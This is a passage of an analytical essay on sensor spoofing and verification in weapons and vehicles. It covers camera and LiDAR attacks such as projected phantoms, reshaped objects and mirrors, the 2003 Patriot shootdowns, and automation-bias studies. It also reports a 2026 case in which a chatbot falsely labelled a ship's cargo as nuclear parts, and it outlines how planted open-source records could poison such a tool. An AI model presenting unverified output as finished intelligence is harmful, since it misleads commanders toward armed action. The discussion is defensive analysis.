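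Timing matters for the same reason. Khan, Islam and Hasan estimate that the two signals must arrive within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds. The projected picture must also keep changing as the vehicle approaches. Filters on car cameras block much of the infrared light, and sunlight and dust weaken the pattern. A laser that is too bright may dazzle the camera instead of producing a recognisable shape. The survey includes an earlier trial of the phantom, which was also digital and used a single scene.

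Some of these obstacles would be smaller in war. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can measure its calibration, and other drones of the same model are probably built almost identically. A defender can also prepare the ground around a fixed site. But a drone approaches from an uncertain direction and height, often from much further away than 40 metres. Many armed drones also carry no LiDAR.

A decoy such as a heated inflatable tank is a simpler way to get several sensors to agree, especially if it has a metal frame to reflect radar. The attacker doesn't have to synchronise the signals, and they stay consistent as the drone moves, because they all come from one object.

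### One object shaped to fool both sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already used a single object to attack both sensors, though their aim was to hide the object. Their method, MSF-ADV, changes the shape of an ordinary object such as a traffic cone, which alters both the shading in the camera image and the positions of the LiDAR points. As with the printed patterns, a computer made small changes that lowered the detectors' scores until neither detector reported the object, although the cone still looked like a slightly battered cone.

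The team tested combinations of detectors from Apollo and Autoware, the two open-source driving systems, in 100 KITTI scenes for each type of object. The detectors had found every object in its normal shape. They missed the reshaped cones and benches in all scenes, and the reshaped toy cars in 91 to 97 per cent. The team also tested a cone with random dents of a similar size, a kind of control that *Cross-Modal Phantom* lacks. These dents hid the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes, so the attack's success depended on the calculated shape.

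The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, an older Apollo LiDAR detector found an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 frames, and a printed cube with a calculated shape in 1 of 108. The team lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera. They tested both sensors together on a model road, using a cone less than a sixth of its full size, and both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none.

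Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, because late-fusion systems differ in what they do with a disagreement. The rule determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool:

| The system reports an object if | To add a phantom, the attacker must fool | To hide a real object, the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors detects it | one sensor | both sensors |
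| both of two sensors detect it | both sensors | one sensor |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | two sensors | two sensors |

No rule for combining two sensors' detections protects equally well against false objects and the removal of real ones. A weapon could therefore require both sensors to confirm a target but let either one report a person or vehicle that should stop the strike.

MSF-ADV required full knowledge of the detectors, and the team avoided large objects because they are hard to print. Reshaping a missile launcher would take much more work than reshaping a cone. The method is therefore better evidence that two sensors can share a weakness than that armies could use this attack.

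### Attacks on the sensor that dominates

An attacker may not need to fool both sensors if the fused result depends mostly on one. Khan and Hasan cite earlier attacks that alter a single sensor's data in order to upset the combined result. A simplified formula shows how this can work:

fused score = 0.8 × LiDAR score + 0.2 × camera score

A LiDAR phantom with a score of 0.9 gets a combined score of 0.72 even when the camera's score is zero, so a system that reports anything above 0.5 would report it. A neural network combines its inputs in a more complicated way, but it can learn a similar imbalance if one sensor was more useful in training. Designers can check for this by blanking out each sensor in turn and recording how the detections change. *Cross-Modal Phantom* lacks the controls that would have done much the same.

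An attacker can also exploit the fact that a camera records direction but not distance. In the earlier formula, a point 2 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead falls on the same pixel as a point 1 metre to the right and 20 metres ahead. An attacker can therefore place false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight, and the software will attach the real car's camera scores to them. Researchers call this a frustum attack, after the widening region of space that a patch of the image covers. The data from the two sensors match, but the system may put the car at the wrong distance. A weapon aimed at that position could miss the car and hit whatever is nearby.

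### Mirrors and ordinary mismatches

Mirrors deceive a LiDAR with its own light. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, the sensor assumes that it travelled in a straight line:

reported distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

An object reflected in a mirror appears to the LiDAR to be behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Pulse fingerprints do not help, because the returning pulse came from the LiDAR itself. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it.

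*Seeing is Deceiving* tested both effects on a real car running Autoware. Enlarging the mirrored area changed the software's label for the phantom from "unknown" to "car", with a confidence that rose from 65 to 74 per cent. With the software driving at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the phantom. In separate trials with the car parked, a mirror made a traffic cone 4 metres ahead disappear from the LiDAR data, and the software marked the space as free.

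The researchers argue that fusion would struggle with such phantoms because sensors often disagree in normal driving. At night, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects clearly. A reflective road sign may show up clearly on camera but return few LiDAR points. Software that tolerates these mismatches may also tolerate an object created by a mirror. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since the detector in their experiments used only LiDAR data.

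They also assume that the phantom would not appear in the camera image. An ordinary mirror also reflects visible light, so a camera mounted near the LiDAR might record the same reflected object in the same direction. The two sensors would then agree on a false object without the attacker having to synchronise anything.

### Why half the sensors is the limit

Adding sensors helps only while the attacker controls a minority of them. Suppose four sensors measure the distance to a vehicle, and two report 100 metres while two report 300. Either the vehicle is at 100 metres and an attacker controls the sensors that report 300, or it is at 300 metres and the attacker controls the other two. Both explanations fit the readings, so no algorithm can choose between them from the readings alone.

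Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general version of this limit. They describe a system whose state *x* (for example, an object's position and velocity) changes by a known rule, and whose sensors produce readings *y*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The attack *e* is zero for an honest sensor and can take any value for a compromised one. If the attacker controls up to *q* sensors, an algorithm can always recover the true state only on this condition:

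for any two different states, more than 2*q* sensors give different readings at some time

If only 2*q* sensors could tell two states apart, the attacker could compromise half of them and make them imitate the wrong state, which recreates the tie in the example. A system with *p* sensors has at most *p* that can tell any two states apart, so *q* must be less than *p* ÷ 2. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that, given enough time steps, almost all systems of this kind reach the maximum *q*, which is one compromised sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six.

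When a camera and a LiDAR disagree, one of them is wrong, but their readings alone cannot show which. If an attacker controls both, they may not disagree at all.

A majority of uncompromised sensors is not always enough. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, two of them compromised. One uncompromised sensor would give the same reading in either of two possible states, so it cannot distinguish them. The other four split evenly, two uncompromised against two compromised. The same can happen when a weapon has to distinguish a bus from a troop carrier. A radar that measures only speed does not count towards the majority, because both vehicles can travel at the same speed.

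The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The system follows known linear equations, and honest sensors make no errors. Real sensors are noisy, which makes small false signals harder to find.
- The attacker can set a compromised sensor to any value, but controls the same sensors throughout.
- The algorithm knows nothing in advance about the state or about which sensors are safe. A sensor that the attacker cannot reach, or knowledge that rules out some states, can break a tie.
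- The algorithm must be right for every state and every attack. Beyond the limit it may still be right much of the time, particularly against a clumsy attacker.

The theorem does not apply directly to early fusion, because the equations do not describe a neural network that recognises vehicles. The argument about ties still applies whenever two explanations fit the same data.

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the limit is too strict. One of Liu's methods calculates the state repeatedly, leaving out a different group of sensors each time, and looks for an answer that recurs. This can work even when more than half the sensors are compromised, if the false readings are inconsistent with one another. But suppose three of five sensors are compromised, and each sensor can determine the state alone. The two uncompromised sensors give the true answer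 twice, while the other three can all give the same false answer. The method may therefore help against scattered faults, but a coordinated attacker can defeat it.

### Acting when two explanations remain

If several explanations fit the readings, the system can look for an action that is safe under all of them. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) presents an algorithm that does this for the same type of system. For every group of sensors that could all be uncompromised, the algorithm calculates the states that fit the group's readings. It then chooses a control command that keeps the vehicle within safe bounds in every case. Tan, Ong and colleagues show in the paper that the list of possible states is finite as long as the uncompromised sensors alone could always identify the state.

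A drone that cannot tell whether a parked vehicle is a launcher or a bus can usually hold fire safely, whichever it is. An air-defence crew may have no safe option. If a radar echo could be either a missile or an airliner, firing is disastrous if it is an airliner, and waiting is disastrous if it is a missile. Tan and colleagues' method also depends on sufficiently favourable conditions, since there may be no command that keeps the vehicle safe in all the possible states.

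### What independence requires

The limit applies to the number of sensors that an attacker has to compromise separately, which may be far smaller than the number of devices. Fawzi and colleagues treat a hijacked data link like a hijacked sensor. A computer that handles data from both a camera and a LiDAR is therefore a common cause of error, as NORAD's computer was in 1979. The two sensors may also share a clock, a calibration file or a satellite navigation receiver.

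Sensors that respond to different physical effects are harder to deceive at the same time. Cameras and LiDARs both depend on reflected light, so a mirror or an unusual shape can affect both. *Seeing is Deceiving* tested a thermal camera. The mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool panel against the warmer road, and the place where the LiDAR had reported a phantom car was the same temperature as its surroundings. Radar might also help, but Cao and colleagues, who did not test it, warn that a change of shape may affect it too.

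A second viewpoint helps against projected images and mirrors. An infrared picture projected on the road may look like a pedestrian to the targeted camera, but from the side it looks like a stretched patch on the ground. The sensors need to be far apart because, for an object 30 metres away, moving a sensor 1 metre sideways changes its view by only 2 degrees, while moving it 10 metres changes it by 18. This separation usually requires a second vehicle or drone, which also has its own computer and data link. A second viewpoint is less useful against a good decoy tank, which looks real from every side.

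Using different detection software gives less protection than it may appear to. A toy car shaped to fool one combination of detectors in the MSF-ADV study also fooled the others about 75 per cent of the time. This figure probably overstates how well such attacks carry over to unrelated software, because the combinations overlapped. The team made four of them from two camera detectors and two LiDAR detectors, so two of the three alternatives to any combination shared a detector with it. But separate programs can still have the same blind spot if they were trained on the same data. For example, two LiDAR detectors trained on scenes with cars pasted into them may both accept a pasted phantom.

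Finally, the system has to compare the sensors' reports before it merges them. It can do this and still use early fusion by running a separate detector on each sensor alongside the fused one. These extra detectors can be fast and accurate. Lang and colleagues ran PointPillars in about 16 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and using only LiDAR data, it detected cars better than the fusion methods of the time. But if an attacker has fooled both sensors, their reports will match, and only a source with different physics or a different viewpoint can reveal the false object.

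### Tested defences and the price of false alarms

Cao and colleagues tested several defences against their reshaped objects. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate for the cone from 100 to 66 per cent without making the detectors miss more normal cones. Retraining the camera detector on attacked images cut the rate for a bench to 69 per cent, also without making it miss more normal benches. A quick form of adversarial training reduced the bench rate only to 95 per cent. Even with the best defence, about two in three attacks succeeded, and the attacker had not adapted to it. The team measured whether the detectors still found real objects, but that is little guide to how many extra phantoms the defences might cause.

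The evidence for cross-checks between sensors is weaker. The thermal camera worked in the examples the mirror researchers showed, but they gave no false-alarm rate. This check could wrongly flag a real object as a phantom if the object is at the same temperature as the road, which is most likely on hot days. Rain or dirt on the lens can also hide heat differences, and the resolution of thermal cameras is usually too low to pick out small or distant mirrors. The researchers also proposed a monitor that would flag conflicts between LiDAR and camera, but did not build one. They warned that a simple version could discard a real pedestrian whom the camera missed at night.

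Even a low error rate can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a system compares 20 objects ten times a second, and ordinary conditions cause a mismatch in 1 per cent of comparisons. It will find two mismatches a second on average with no attacker present. Requiring a mismatch to last for ten comparisons in a row filters out brief glitches, but not the persistent mismatch that occurs when the camera misses a pedestrian throughout a dark stretch of road.

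Waiting also gives a phantom more time to do harm. With the mirror at one of the tested angles, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car braked hard at once. At 8 km/h, the car would have travelled about 2 metres during a one-second check. At 50 km/h, it would travel about 14 metres and reach the phantom's position before the check finished.

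## The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies what its radar detects. Both times, the computer wrongly classified the aircraft as a threat without any enemy spoofing, and the battery fired before anyone had independently confirmed the classification.

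The Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 in the morning, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado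 GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The computer recognised missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

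The battalion headquarters was a second source of information, with voice and data links and a wider picture of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

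The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links and software to match one another's tracks. Even if the battery had had its missing equipment, it might not have received the data that could have identified the Tornado as friendly.

### What a missing reply proves

The identification request was part of a system called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". A radar site or aircraft sends a coded request, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and the Tornado also carried the encrypted Mode 4.

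Both IFF modes failed that night, for different reasons. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, possibly because the battery had poor communications with headquarters. The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. A procedure existed for flying with a failed IFF, but the crew did not know theirs had failed.

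A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can't easily produce one, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Hostile objects almost never reply, so the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. It counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply, silence raises the odds that an object is hostile from 1:4,000 to 1:40. Even if only one in 1,000 fails to reply, four out of five silent objects are friendly.

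An object's flight profile adds evidence of a threat, but less if the criteria also fit a landing jet. The crew could not treat the missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply as a separate check on the computer's classification, because the lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria. Repeating the IFF query would not have helped, since a transponder without power never replies. In Mode 1, the missing reply provided no evidence, because the battery lacked the codes to send a query.

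The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times over 41,000 flights. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce two wrong engagements in two million observations. An enemy could raise that rate by jamming IFF, which would make working transponders seem silent too.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, they tried to ensure this by keeping the launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

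On 2 April, the Patriot system reported a phantom ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. At the end of the interceptor's flight, its seeker searched for the target and instead found the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier. The interceptor shot down the aircraft, killing White.

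NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a different account from US Central Command, in which two batteries mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Central Command did not explain the mistake in its published summary. Hawley's version is more detailed and explains the launch without assuming that anyone meant to fire. The state of the jet's IFF and the crews' exact decision time remain unclear. If Hawley is right, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the track did not come from his aircraft.

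This time, headquarters could speak to the batteries, but its check on them still failed. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. If two batteries did report the same missile, their agreement was weak confirmation, because the same interference could have affected both radars.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in combat in 1991 because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual control. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in the results led to complacency. The Army then reduced both the training and the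 experience of its crews. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the 2003 investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, nine correct ones against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The system was right about four times in five when it fired, which could easily have strengthened the crews' trust. But on these figures, crews fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile only once, when they shot down the Tornado.

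*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. The argument fits two problems with the Patriot that better training alone would not have corrected: its broad criteria for identifying missiles and an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to intervene.

### Experiments on automation bias

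Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a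 human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice should contradict a person's first answer about half the time, so participants probably switched in nearly half of those disagreements. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background in AI may therefore make people too trusting of its advice.

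Switching is not always a mistake, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to defer to an adviser. They were also not soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or under and had attended university. Except for practice accuracy, the figures in the table come from the easier rounds with AI advice.

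| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The true difference between the public and the cadets may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. If both groups did as well as they had during practice, wrong advice overturned about a third of the public's correct answers but only about a tenth of the cadets'. The cadets also responded more to the adviser's record, switching nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively.

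Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the cadets' resistance, but they did not test this. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

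Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI, but another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

### Whether an operator counts as a second source

An operator who sees only a missile symbol has little basis for disagreeing, so the operator's approval is not independent confirmation. Petrov, by contrast, had his own knowledge of the satellites and American strategy.

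In the missile-warning example, one satellite alarm left a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. If an operator who sees only the alarm approves 99 per cent of real alarms and 95 per cent of false ones, approval barely changes that probability. If a different operator has separate data and therefore approves 99 per cent of real alarms but only 5 per cent of false ones, approval raises it to about 66 per cent. Both operators would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every shot, but the first would approve 19 times as many false alarms.

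Medicine provides some evidence for the value of separate data. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists did no better on average when they received an AI's predictions, but improved when they received contextual information that the AI did not have. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also treated them as statistically independent of their own information. The second error resembles treating an operator's approval as new evidence when the operator has only read the computer's screen. Radiologists have more time than a missile crew, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

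Separate human observers can also make the same error. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and then snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led both teams to expect an enemy. Ramos argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in ground combat, but thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped that day.

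People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### When there are only seconds to decide

The main argument against waiting for confirmation is that a missile may arrive first. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley criticizes automatic mode but accepts that a high level of automation is necessary when many missiles arrive at once. Operators who insisted on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed.

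The response to the F/A-18 shootdown shows the drawback of a strict rule. The Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a battery can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

A designer might therefore let the system fire quickly at ballistic missiles but require confirmation for anything that could be an aircraft. Even a short delay for confirmation could have saved the Tornado, but this rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had classified the phantom as a ballistic missile. An enemy able to create phantoms would also make them resemble whichever class of target needed the least confirmation.

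Confirmation takes less time if the data reaches the crew before they need it. A working data link could have shown friendly aircraft on the battery's screen throughout, so the crew would not have had to call headquarters during the one minute they had. Operators can also keep checking after launch, because they can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board found there had been enough evidence to abort before the F/A-18 was hit, and recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. Aborting helps only if someone is looking for contrary evidence and recognises it within seconds.

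### What changed after 2003

The RAF's commander of strike forces recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that every type of IFF failure trigger a cockpit warning. In 2004, the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing these recommendations. They address the Tornado's fault, since its crew could have followed the procedure for a failed IFF if they had known theirs had failed.

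The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture, giving operators more control over Patriot, and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor helps Patriot crews identify friendly aircraft without relying on a transponder, although an enemy who discovers the route could use it too.

The Army added more oversight to the decision to fire. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had not made the training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that any amount of training can make people good at watching a reliable system for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute. The US directive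 on autonomous weapons requires controls for operators, but operators cannot use them well without data that the controls do not provide.

### Later shootdowns

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One jet was lost after its crew ejected, and the second missile passed just behind another jet. Seck summarises the Navy's investigation in *Five minutes of chaos*. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. Link 16, the data network connecting ships and aircraft, had also become less reliable and was out for about three hours that evening. The ship's crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown" and misidentified at least one as an anti-ship missile.

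As with the Tornado, the crew lacked an identification that a working system should have supplied, but this crew was also wrong about the state of its own equipment. The strike group then got much better information from a second source, a radio call saying, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the Navy also blamed too little joint training and the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup," which can prevent a mistake only if a second person is willing to challenge the first.

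More recently, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. All six crew members survived. Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that Central Command called it an apparent friendly-fire incident involving Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites reports that a Kuwaiti fighter responding to Iranian drones fired the missiles, though Central Command had not publicly confirmed this. If the reports are correct, having a pilot in the attacking aircraft did not prevent the error.

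On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and was rescued. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Central Command has not released its full findings, so it is still unknown whether the first error came from a sensor, a data link or a person.

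## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, American commanders prepared to board a Chinese ship without knowing that a chatbot had supplied the central claim against it, whereas the Patriot crews knew that the symbols on their screens came from a radar. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

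### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a full summary of CNN's account. During the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations command entered intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest (the list of goods on board) into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

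Commanders are used to relying on reports in that format. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they treated the claim as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft taking off and armed boarding teams getting ready. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI, and traced the claim to the chatbot's mistake. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

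The second use of AI added no evidence. It only made an unchecked answer look like finished intelligence work.

Nothing in the public account suggests that the commanders had to hurry. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but a cargo ship travelling at 28 km/h covers only about 170 kilometres in six hours. Unless the ship was about to reach port, officials could have spent those hours checking the claim and still intercepted the ship.

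### What remains unknown

Some of the most dramatic details come from only one or two people. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text at length. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other source, said planes were in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war". A boarding could have caused a crisis, but it isn't public whether anyone had given the final order, and nobody can know how China would have responded.

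CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, a plausible falsehood made up by the chatbot, but the chatbot may instead have misread a real entry in the manifest, such as an industrial part that also has nuclear uses. CNN also did not give the ship's destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot. The most important gap is why officials looked at the report again, because the answer would show whether a routine check caught the error or somebody happened to have doubts.

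The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. The military does not appear to have explained the episode publicly since. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the episode, the Minab school strike and any similar failures the military has not disclosed.

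### A false threat without a spoofer

The commanders faced the same problem as the operator of a spoofed weapon. They received a false threat classification in a normal-looking form and could not see where it came from. The episode is therefore relevant to spoofing, even though nobody is known to have deceived the analyst or the chatbot.

An enemy could have caused the same report on purpose. The chatbot used open sources as well as secret ones, so someone without access to classified systems could have published a false shipping record for it to find. The chatbot would then have combined that record with genuine intercepts in one answer, and the commanders would have had no way to tell them apart.

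A deliberate deception would be harder to catch than an accident. The attacker could choose the ship and the moment, perhaps during a war when commanders already expected such cargo, and could plant matching evidence where anyone checking the claim was likely to look. Tracing the claim to the chatbot was enough to expose an accidental error, but to catch an attacker, officials would also have to trace the documents behind the chatbot's answer and find out who created them.

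The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in supporting systems, including conventional platforms and sensors, may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make nuclear decisions. The false report about a cargo ship was far removed from a launch order, but it could have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

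### One source that looks like several

Circular reporting happens when information from one source arrives through several channels and appears to come from several sources. Suppose a regional command summarises the analyst's report, and a second headquarters repeats the summary without naming its origin. An officer who finds all three documents may think that three organisations independently reached the same conclusion. Chatbots that search intelligence databases make this easier, because one chatbot can retrieve a report that another helped to write and present it as new evidence. There is no public evidence that this happened with the ship.

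Ynet, The Maritime Executive and The Straits Times all relay CNN's article about the episode, and the senators' letter cites "a public report". A reader who finds all of them still has only one investigation, based on accounts from four people.

Details also change as others repeat them. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered the use of AI, whereas according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered the use of AI. The senators' letter says Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false intelligence, whereas according to Ynet's summary, the command supplied the information that the analyst started from. Such differences can make copied accounts look more independent than they are.

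Undetected copying weakens a second report in the same way that shared false alarms weaken a second sensor. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 suspect ships carries weapons parts. A source always reports the parts when they are aboard, and wrongly reports them for 2 per cent of other ships. One report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. If a second report agrees, its value depends on *r*, the chance that it is only a copy of the first:

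likelihood ratio of the second report = 1 ÷ [*r* + 0.02 × (1 − *r*)]

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Probability that the parts are aboard |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 9% |
| Certain | 5% |

When a second report agrees with the first, it is more likely to be a copy, because copies always agree and independent reports often don't. In this example, if 10 per cent of all second reports are copies, copies make up about 62 per cent of the second reports that agree with the first.

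### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where a claim came from and what people or software did to it on the way. For the ship, it might have had four entries:

1. The manifest data, with who obtained it and when.
2. The analyst's question, with the name and version of the chatbot.
3. The documents the chatbot retrieved, and its answer.
4. The finished report, with the name of anyone who had compared the answer with the manifest.

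Commanders could then have seen that the nuclear claim first appeared in the third entry, a chatbot's answer. An officer can also use provenance records to detect circular reporting. The officer traces each report back to its earliest entries and counts two reports as one source if they have the same origin. In the example above, this would replace an uncertain 30 per cent with either 71 or 5 per cent.

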